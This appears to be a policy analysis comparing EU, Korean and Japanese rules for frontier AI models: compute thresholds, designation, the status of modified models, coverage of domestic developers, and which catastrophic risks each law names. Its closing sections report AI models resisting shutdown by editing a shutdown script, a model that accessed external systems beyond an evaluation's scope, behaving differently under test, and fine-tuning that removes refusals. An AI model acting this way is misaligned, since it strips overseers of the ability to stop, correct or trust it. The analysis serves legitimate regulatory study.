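According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), such arguments should concern the model's capabilities. Benchmark results well below those of the leading models would be relevant. Pointing to safeguards would do little to help a provider with a very capable model, since the law requires safeguards for models in this tier.

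Providers of models trained with just over 10²⁵ floating-point operations should find it easier over time to rebut the presumption that their models have high-impact capabilities. The standard for those capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so more models will pass the threshold without coming close to the most advanced ones.

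Classification also affects models that a company uses only internally. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that builds a frontier model into its own expenses software therefore cannot rely on this exception. The research exemptions still apply, and it remains unclear whether a recital can extend the Act's articles this far.

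### Designation below the threshold

*Article 51*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets the Commission designate a model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles (such as biological sequences), benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

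The Annex also considers a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The Commission can designate a model for equivalent impact instead of equivalent capability, so it could in principle designate a popular model with unexceptional capabilities. A provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons.

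Designation covers the most obvious gap in a compute rule, which is that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations may still be unusually capable. But designation is slower. Providers above the threshold must notify the Commission themselves, while for a model below it, someone outside the company must notice its capabilities and persuade the Commission to act, possibly after the release.

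### Korea's three criteria

Article 24 of Korea's Enforcement Decree contains the criteria, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). A system comes under the frontier duty only if all of these are true:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its maker has "constructed and operated" it with the "most advanced AI technology".
- It could have a "widespread and significant impact" on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

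The quoted words come from BSA's English translation. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration describe the last criterion more briefly, as a broad impact on fundamental rights.

Many summaries of the Korean test leave out part of it. Cooley gives compute as the only criterion. BSA lists all three criteria but states a page later that any AI above 10²⁶ FLOP "will be considered in-scope". The other two criteria matter for the one-trillion-parameter model in the table, because the EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, while Korea requires more than the compute criterion.

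The second criterion has no numerical threshold. It may also let a system drop out of the rules as it ages, since today's most advanced technology will soon be surpassed. The third criterion is circular because a developer has to know whether its system poses a widespread and serious risk before it knows whether it must identify and assess the system's risks. A developer that looks less carefully is more likely to conclude that the duty does not apply. The EU avoids this problem by presuming the risk and making the provider disprove it.

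In South Korea, the developer appears to make the first decision about whether its model qualifies. A company can ask MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI, the separate category for sensitive uses such as loan screening, but Shin & Kim describe no such procedure for high-performance AI. They also describe no duty to announce that a system has passed 10²⁶. MSIT finds out when the developer submits the results of its risk assessment and mitigation, for which the September 2025 draft notice allowed three months after "confirmation", according to Baker Botts. MSIT could disagree with a developer that filed nothing, but only if it suspected that the system qualified, and during the grace period it investigates only in exceptional cases.

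Korea also has no mechanism comparable to the EU's Annex XIII for covering a system below 10²⁶, though a Korean bill deals with designating high-risk models. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the compute standard, though the government expected some to. Min thought the figure would ensure that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". That prediction looks too strong for the compute criterion alone, since a developer with 100,000 of the chips described above would pass 10²⁶ in about a month. The other two criteria give a company more room to argue that it is outside the rules.

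### Companies that modify a model

Developers often start from someone else's model, so both regimes need a rule for when further training makes the second company responsible. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly affect the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure and the original carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

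For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

Korea's draft notice counts the original developer's compute together with the compute used by a company that later modifies the model. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" that brings an AI within the criteria takes on the full set of duties. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the modification is substantial and the other two criteria are met, the second company has all the Korean duties. The developer has none under Article 32, because its own model falls short of the criteria. In the EU, the developer has the systemic-risk duties from the start. The second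 company normally does not become a provider of the model, because it used less than a third of the original compute.

BSA objects that the company that knows least about the original training would have to document all of it. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping duties narrow, but the example supports its point. BSA proposes limiting the second company's duties to the risks its own changes create, as the EU guidelines do. On its own, this change would leave nobody in Korea responsible for risks already in the original model.

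Both rules also miss some dangerous changes. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. In the EU, a company that does this will usually stay below the one-third threshold, although the Commission can still examine individual cases. The main safeguard is that the original provider should have anticipated such tampering when it assessed the model.

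### Japan has no threshold

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no compute threshold, no notification duty and no power to designate a model. The G7 code of conduct is addressed to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems" but also sets no numerical threshold, so each developer decides for itself whether the code covers it.

In April 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Activates AI Strategy Council Under Basic AI Plan, Ending Soft-Law Era* reported that an expert team was expected to propose technical definitions of "high-impact" frontier models in the third quarter of the year. It attributed the date to unnamed legal analysts and said there was no official timeline. Other parts of the article are unreliable. It dates the approval of the Basic Plan to mid-April 2026, but the Cabinet adopted its first plan in December 2025. It also claims that the definitions would set the scope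 of the Act's "most demanding provisions", but the Act has no special provisions for such models. A definition from the team could guide voluntary practice, but binding duties would need new legislation.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The EU and Korea use training compute as a proxy for risk, on the theory that more compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours lighter regulation, calls Korea's compute threshold "blunt" and recommends oversight based on performance. Developers can now improve a model in several ways without a matching increase in its counted training compute.

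One of them is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" and so passes on some of the teacher's ability using relatively little compute. If the student is the 100-billion-parameter model in the table and the teacher is the one-trillion-parameter model, training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the teacher writes one trillion of the student's ten trillion training tokens, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ is under the EU threshold. If the teacher writes three trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which puts the student over the threshold.

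Recital 111 counts that generation step but does not mention the 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher. Counting that compute too would put the student, and almost every other small model distilled from a large one, far above both thresholds. If it is excluded, a student can gain much of a frontier model's capability while staying below them.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because a given amount of computation may improve a particular skill, such as programming or finding security flaws, much more than the same amount of ordinary pre-training would. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Both regimes count this computation. An early example was R1, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding benchmarks.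 R1 was DeepSeek's V3 model with further training, mainly reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The later training added comparatively little computation.

Test-time computation is the work a model does while answering. Models often perform better when they can reason at length, try several solutions or run as a team of agents, and none of this counts as training. If the 100-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, it uses around 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a thirty-millionth of its training compute. A customer with a large budget could therefore get much better performance from a model than its training compute suggests. This matters mostly for models below the threshold, because the EU requires providers to assess models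 above it anyway, and a competent assessment would test them with long reasoning and tools.

A small, specialised model may also be dangerous. For example, a biology model that helps to design harmful proteins could fall well below both figures. In the EU, it might not count as a general-purpose model, in which case it could not be designated either.

Solving these problems would move the threshold in opposite directions. A threshold meant to catch models able to cause a certain amount of harm should fall as developers learn to do more with less compute, while one meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as the largest training runs grow. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities follows the second approach, and in its 2024 questions and answers the Commission describes future updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models. A model as dangerous as the most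 advanced models of 2026 could then leave the upper tier by 2028 only because others had overtaken it.

The case for keeping compute as the criterion is still strong. The figure is available before training, and officials can check it against hardware records. Capability test results, by contrast, depend on how hard the tester tries and what tools the model has, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A compute threshold also spares small companies from the rules, since training a model above the Commission's threshold cost tens of millions of euros by its 2024 estimate. Finally, abilities that nobody has yet tested are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs.

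Compute works best as a simple way to decide which models to examine more closely. The EU uses it roughly this way, because a provider can argue that its model should be exempt and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Korea's other two criteria can only exclude systems, so a distilled model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside Article 32 even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous.

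### Proposals to change the thresholds

The EU's July 2026 amendment did not change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The European Commission (2025) lists it among the parts of the Act that can be updated, and has already changed a related threshold. According to Orrick, a working paper in early 2025 suggested that a model might count as general-purpose at 10²² FLOP. The final guidelines raised this to 10²³ within months. That figure was only guidance, so the Commission could change it without giving the Parliament or the Council a chance to object.

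Korea may reconsider whether to use compute as a criterion. In December 2025 MSIT decided to keep the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the Act's duties (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to improve the Act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion and whether the duty should apply to models instead of systems.

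## Whether European, Korean and Japanese models are covered

Of the leading developers in the EU, Korea and Japan, only Mistral, in Paris, has a new model that may exceed the compute threshold in its own jurisdiction. Korea's best models used one or two per cent of the training compute at which Korean duties begin. Japan has no threshold. For now, the binding frontier rules in the EU and Korea therefore apply mainly to foreign companies.

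The table's estimates are calculated at six operations per active parameter per token, using the developers' figures, unless another basis is given. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (France, 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | None |
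| Mistral Large 4 (France, 2026) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | Unknown | 0.5–2 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time |
| K-EXAONE (LG, Korea, 2026) | 236 billion | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | LG's own figure |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG, Korea, 2026) | 750 billion | 37 billion | Unknown | Above 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Built from K-EXAONE |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom, Korea, 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Formula |
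| Solar Open 2 (Upstage, Korea, 2026) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Formula |
| Motif 3 (Motif, Korea, 2026) | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Formula |
| PLaMo-100B (Preferred Networks, Japan, 2024) | 100 billion | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Formula |
| tsuzumi 2 (NTT, Japan, 2025) | 30 billion | 30 billion | Unknown | Unknown | None |
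| Sarashina (SoftBank, Japan, 2025) | 460 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 (Japan, 2025) | About 700 billion | About 40 billion | Unknown | Unknown | None |

### Mistral and the EU threshold

Mistral released a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Mistral lists 49 billion active parameters in its documentation. At that size, the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 34 trillion training tokens, slightly less than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported using for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

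The hardware gives another estimate of the training compute. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers normally achieve only a fraction of that in training. At 10 per cent of the maximum, the total is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 40 per cent it is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

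SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) helps to narrow this range. It describes a budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, which belong to the same generation as Mistral's. Dividing the compute estimate for A.X K2 by the number of chips and the time gives about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. At the same rate, Mistral's two months come to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the EU threshold.

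Mistral then trained the model for another three weeks before publishing its weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That training also counts towards the total, which rises to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ if Mistral used all 4,000 chips for it. Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold, but an outsider can't be sure without the token count or the chips' actual speed.

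Mistral has both figures. If they put the model above 10²⁵, the company had to notify the Commission, probably well before the October preview. The hardware figures don't show whether Mistral, or any other European provider, has notified a model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so a European model in that category should appear there.

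Mistral would also have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption. In its launch announcement, Mistral calls Large 4 its largest and most capable model and compares it with the best open models. If Large 4 is well behind the best closed models, Mistral could argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

The classification matters because Mistral promotes the model for cybersecurity and has published its weights. Franzen reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before publishing them. If the model falls below the upper tier, such testing is largely voluntary.

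Less is known about Mistral Large 3, the company's previous flagship. Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 96 days. Nvidia's model card, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the training data as undisclosed.

### Korea's national model project

In June 2025 the Korean government announced a project to develop an "independent AI foundation model". It wanted a world-class Korean model that would make the country less dependent on foreign ones, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026).

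The government runs the project as a tournament and chose five of the fifteen consortia that applied, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The government gives the teams chips, data and money for recruitment, and eliminates some about every six months. The total public budget is around $350 million.

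Two teams left in January 2026. NC AI finished last, and the government disqualified Naver Cloud for using image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. The start-up Motif Technologies joined through an extra selection round. On 18 August MSIT eliminated Motif as well, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

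A week earlier, MSIT had announced that Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks AI development, listed all four teams' 2026 models as "notable". At that point only the United States, China and Korea had notable models from 2026. Epoch uses the label for models that are, for example, influential, widely used or better than earlier ones at some task. The label is unrelated to Korea's legal criteria, and all four models are far below the compute threshold.

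To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, A.X K2 would need about 60 times its estimated compute, Solar Open 2 about 90 times and Motif 3 about 100 times. The Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 multiples are based on figures in the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), respectively. Even if SK Telecom's 512 chips had run at full speed for all 70 days, which does not happen in practice, A.X K2's total would have been about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

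The training compute of LG's newest model, K-EXAONE 2.0, is harder to estimate. LG made it by enlarging the first K-EXAONE and training it further. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first model, which matches the formula. The model card for K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, gives the number of parameters but not the number of tokens. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, LG would have had to train the enlarged model on about 440 trillion more tokens, 40 times as many as it used for the first.

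These developers are below the threshold because they lack chips. LG's report on the first K-EXAONE mentions Korea's relative shortage of AI chips and data centres. SK Telecom had about 16 trillion tokens of candidate training data but used roughly half because its computing budget and schedule did not allow more.

### Which models meet Korea's criteria

The government thought in September 2025 that no model yet met the compute standard, The Asia Business Daily reported, but public estimates suggest that at least one did. The database *Compute-intensive models* puts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times Korea's threshold. The estimate is based on the training time for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

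Officials may have been reluctant to rely on an outsider's estimate, since developers rarely publish their compute. An official count of zero may mean only that no company has said it qualifies. Grok-3 would also have to meet the other two criteria, and xAI could argue that newer models have overtaken it.

### Japan's developers

Japan supports domestic models through GENIAC, which the economy ministry and its research funding agency, NEDO, started in 2024. The programme subsidises computing power for companies that train foundation models, including Preferred Networks and Rakuten. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B under the programme, using about an eighth of the EU's compute threshold.

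One can estimate how much training data would take the other Japanese models over the thresholds. NTT's tsuzumi 2, which was designed to run on a single graphics chip, would have needed 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Rakuten AI 3.0 would have needed about 42 trillion. The estimate for SoftBank's Sarashina is less certain. If all 460 billion of its parameters were active for every token, fewer than four trillion tokens would be enough to pass the EU threshold, but if it is a mixture of experts, it would need several times more.

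Some Japanese developers also start from foreign models. Rakuten, for example, built its first Rakuten AI models on Mistral 7B, so counting only Rakuten's own training would understate the compute used to make them.

None of this affects a developer's duties under Japanese law. The AI Guidelines for Business ask all developers to attend to such matters as safety, security and transparency, whatever the size of their models. For advanced AI systems, they add the principles of the G7's Hiroshima Process. NTT could reasonably conclude that a 30-billion-parameter model for office work is not among "the most advanced AI systems". A Japanese company that offers a model in the EU must still follow the EU's rules.

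### Whether the thresholds protect national champions

Readers may suspect that governments set the thresholds to spare their own companies, and the EU's negotiations give some grounds for this. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed self-regulation. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The December compromise applied the heavier duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold covered the leading American model of the time, while Mistral's published models were much smaller.

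If the purpose was to protect Mistral, however, a fixed threshold was a poor choice, because the company's flagship model had probably reached it less than three years later. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it left the threshold unchanged, although Mistral would have gained from a higher one.

The suspicion is stronger in Korea because MSIT, which administers the AI Basic Act, also runs the national model project. It chooses the teams, arranges chips for them and presents their success as a national achievement. If one of their models passed 10²⁶ FLOP, MSIT would have to regulate a model it had helped to pay for. The ministry does consider safety in the contest, and it praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but it does so to decide which team should win public support.

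Min, a privacy lawyer in Seoul, describes the Korean rules as "carefully engineered to shield corporations from any meaningful burden". Min adds that the government showed its priorities by renaming the National AI Committee the National AI *Strategy* Committee. Min argues that the rules favour industry in general, but does not argue that the compute threshold favours Korean companies over foreign ones.

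The estimates suggest that the four teams' models would almost certainly still have been exempt if Korea had copied the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Korea's threshold, ten times higher, made a difference only to developers whose models fell between the two, and in 2025 those developers were foreign. Epoch AI concentrated its search for models above 10²⁵ on companies known to have enough hardware, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, and none of the companies it named was Korean.

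The higher threshold could start to help Korean developers soon. The government planned to provide about 1,000 B200 chips in the second half of 2026, apparently to each remaining team, since Motif alone had 768. At SK Telecom's estimated rate, a team with 1,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven months but take almost six years to reach 10²⁶. LG wants to keep scaling up, and one of its research heads said that small models alone could not close the gap with the global technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*).

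That advantage may not last either. Kan and colleagues report that Samsung plans a data centre with more than 50,000 Nvidia chips. At the same rate, a developer using 50,000 of them could reach 10²⁶ in about six weeks.

The other explanation is that the thresholds exclude Korean models because these models are less capable and therefore less dangerous. Korean models do trail the leaders. According to LG's own model card, K-EXAONE 2.0 solves 68.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another open model, solves 80.6 per cent. A new dangerous capability is more likely to appear first in an American or Chinese model than in a Korean one.

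But compute is a poor guide to which Korean model is best. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Motif 3 scored 47, Solar Open 2 scored 37, A.X K2 scored 35 and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Ranking the models by compute reverses this order, as far as the estimates go. Kan and colleagues estimate that the total compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost only about $15 million, although they acknowledge that Motif might be accused of tuning the model to benchmarks.

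SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor, with the same number of active parameters, yet A.X K2 scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. If such gains continue, a Korean model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could eventually do what only the largest models can do now and still be exempt in Korea.

The lower relative danger of Korean models therefore explains fairly well why they are exempt today, but not why Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁵, because some models between the two are much more capable than any Korean model. A general wish to regulate lightly explains that choice better than a plan to protect LG or SK Telecom.

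## Which catastrophic risks the rules name

No article in any of the three laws requires frontier model developers to assess the risk of weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattack or loss of control. The EU names all three risks, but only in the preamble to the AI Act and in the voluntary Code of Practice. South Korea's rules refer to harm to life, physical safety and basic rights, whatever causes it. Japan's own guidance mostly concerns misuse and unintended behaviour, and relies on the G7 code of conduct for a list of specific dangers.

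### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Providers of models in the EU's upper tier must assess and mitigate "systemic risk", so the definition of that term decides what they have to look for. Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
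- It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider can't wait until its model has done some damage.

The definition fits some catastrophes awkwardly. If one person used a model to make a pathogen, the deaths would clearly be an effect on public health, but they would not spread along the value chain the way a flaw in a model spreads to every product that uses it. The definition is probably better read as referring to the model's ability to help such a person, which spreads with each copy and each product.

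Recital 110 of the Act removes most of this doubt. It lists concerns that "international approaches" have identified so far, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

Much of this list repeats the G7's 2023 code of conduct almost word for word. The phrase about control matches the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the EU, Japan and South Korea all endorsed. All three had therefore accepted much the same vocabulary before any of them adopted an AI law. Only the EU used that vocabulary in its law, and only in a recital, which creates no duty.

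### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further by committing companies that sign it to assess four "specified systemic risks" for every model in the upper tier, whether or not they think the model poses them. CSET reads the chapter the same way.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping to cause attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or much more harmful |
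| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions |

Three of these risks come mostly from what somebody does with the model, but loss of control can happen without a malicious user. Its definition concerns whether people have a certain ability, so it can be met without anyone being injured. The word "reliably" also makes the definition fairly strict. If a model shuts down on command in 97 tests out of 100, its developer can usually shut it down but can't do so reliably.

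The Code lists several ways loss of control might come about, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and a model creating or improving other AI models on its own.

The chapter requires signatories to consider both a model's capabilities and its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to evade human oversight without tending to do so. The propensities include collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. The Code's glossary also lists AI models as possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

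### How signatories identify further risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They list possible risks based on the kinds of harm in the Act's definition and the Code's examples. The examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power, and risks to privacy and to the welfare of animals and other non-humans.

When drawing up the list, a company must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a signatory with a model similar to OpenAI's would have had to consider it. The company must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel.

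The company then checks each risk against the Act's three conditions. It also considers six features that make a risk more likely to be systemic: whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm.

The risk that a model helps a small group seize power probably grows with the model's capability. The harm would be hard to reverse, and only a few people would be needed to cause it. A company might still decide that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models and leave it out. It could not leave out loss of control for that reason, because the Code already treats that risk as specific to those models.

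Under the Code's precautionary principle, signatories should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, so weak evidence is not a good reason to omit a risk either.

### Korea's wording on life, safety and basic rights

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, but it doesn't name any. The Act comes closest to defining AI safety in Article 12, on the Korea AISI, which refers to protecting people's lives, bodies and property. The impact criterion in the Enforcement Decree covers life, physical safety and basic rights. Neither provision mentions weapons or loss of control.

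As quoted by BSA, MSIT's draft notice on the safety duty defines "risk" as the likelihood that AI will violate people's life, physical safety or basic rights at any stage of its lifecycle, combined with the severity of the potential harm. The EU Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but it doesn't limit the kind of harm. BSA complains that the Korean definition is too vague, which suggests that the draft doesn't list particular dangers.

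The drafts that MSIT published in September 2025 contain the most specific terms. Baker Botts reports that they extend to "non-technical risks such as bias, misuse, autonomy, and transparency". "Misuse" would naturally include weapons and cyberattacks, and "autonomy" is the closest term to loss of control. The guidelines among these drafts are not binding.

Korea's general wording doesn't name weapons, but it covers them because an attack with a nerve agent or a pathogen threatens people's lives. It also covers most serious cyberattacks, since shutting down a hospital or a power grid endangers life, and stealing money or personal data affects basic rights. BSA points out that Articles 10 to 37 of the Korean constitution protect property and privacy as well as physical safety. The wording would even cover a cyberattack that was neither large nor sophisticated.

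Loss of control is harder to fit into the definition because it may lead to harm but is not itself a violation of anyone's rights. A developer has to reason from it to a possible death, injury or rights violation before the definition applies.

Korea's government knew about this risk when the National Assembly passed the Act. Seven months earlier, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, Korea had joined other governments in a statement that named chemical and biological weapons and a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", but the Act contains nothing similar.

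The South Korean government adopted the *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* on 21 August 2026. Their preamble names over-reliance on AI, the weakening of human autonomy, and disinformation that threatens democratic decisions. PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that a footnote in the government's rationale for the principles describes a model that went beyond the intended scope of an evaluation and accessed external systems. The principles have no legal force, though sector guidelines are supposed to build on them.

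### Japan's guidance and the Hiroshima code

Japan's AI Promotion Act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers of improper AI use. The December 2025 guideline is broader. Under it, companies should identify, assess and mitigate the risks of people misusing AI "for unlawful purposes" and address "unintended behaviour or malfunctions", according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026).

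Building a weapon or attacking a power grid is an unlawful purpose, and a model that resists its operators is behaving in an unintended way. But the measures the guideline suggests, such as watermarks and records of where content came from, mainly deal with bad output and would do little about a model that its developer could not switch off.

The AI Guidelines for Business, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), ask companies to avoid harming people's lives, bodies and property. They also ask companies to ensure "controllability" (*seigyo kanōsei*), so that humans can control an AI system where its nature and use require it. This is the closest Japan's domestic guidance comes to addressing loss of control.

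J-AISI's evaluation guide, published in 2024, lists ten aspects of AI safety to test. One is the control of harmful output, such as information about terrorism and crime. Others include high-risk or unintended use, security, and robustness. None of the ten deals specifically with loss of control.

The Hiroshima code of conduct is much more explicit. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It doesn't name loss of control as a general category, so it leaves out resistance to shutdown.

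| Text | Legal weight | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | Guides interpretation | CBRN risks | Offensive cyber capabilities | "Unintended issues of control" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | CBRN | Cyber offence | Named and defined |
| Korean Act and Decree | Binding | Not named | Not named | Not named |
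| Korean draft notice, definition of risk | Binding if adopted | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Korean draft package of 2025 | Guidelines not binding | "Misuse" | "Misuse" | "Autonomy" |
| Japanese guideline of December 2025 | Not binding | "Unlawful purposes" | "Unlawful purposes" | "Unintended behaviour" |
| Japanese AI Guidelines for Business | Not binding | Harm to life and body | Harm to life and property | "Controllability" |
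| J-AISI evaluation guide | Not binding | Information on terrorism | Information on crime | No separate aspect |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary | CBRN risks | Offensive cyber capabilities | Self-replication only |

### A model that resists shutdown

A developer might find in its own tests that a model edits the script meant to switch it off in three out of a hundred runs, though the model has harmed no one. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American research group, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done something similar in some of the group's tests.

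If the developer has signed the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter and the model is in the upper tier, it has to assess this behaviour, because the Code's definition of loss of control expressly includes losing the ability to shut a model down. That definition doesn't contain the word "harmful", so the developer couldn't avoid the assessment by arguing that the resistance has been harmless, even though the Code's list of propensities refers to "harmful resistance to goal modification". It also couldn't dismiss the behaviour for appearing only in a version without safeguards, since the Code counts such versions as part of the model. After the assessment, the developer might conclude that the risk is small.

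A developer that has not signed the Code has only the Act to follow, so it has more room to argue that the risk of a model resisting shutdown is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker models also do it. The Commission could reply that this resistance is only a nuisance until a model is capable enough that it might succeed. The Commission would have to make that case, but it would probably win because Recital 110 mentions issues of control.

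In Korea, if a system meets all three criteria for high-performance AI, its developer must identify risks to life, physical safety or basic rights. The developer could sincerely conclude that a model which sometimes edits a script during a test threatens none of these. MSIT could answer that the definition covers the likelihood of future harm, and that a model nobody can stop may later do something dangerous. The text allows MSIT's reading but doesn't clearly require the developer to adopt it.

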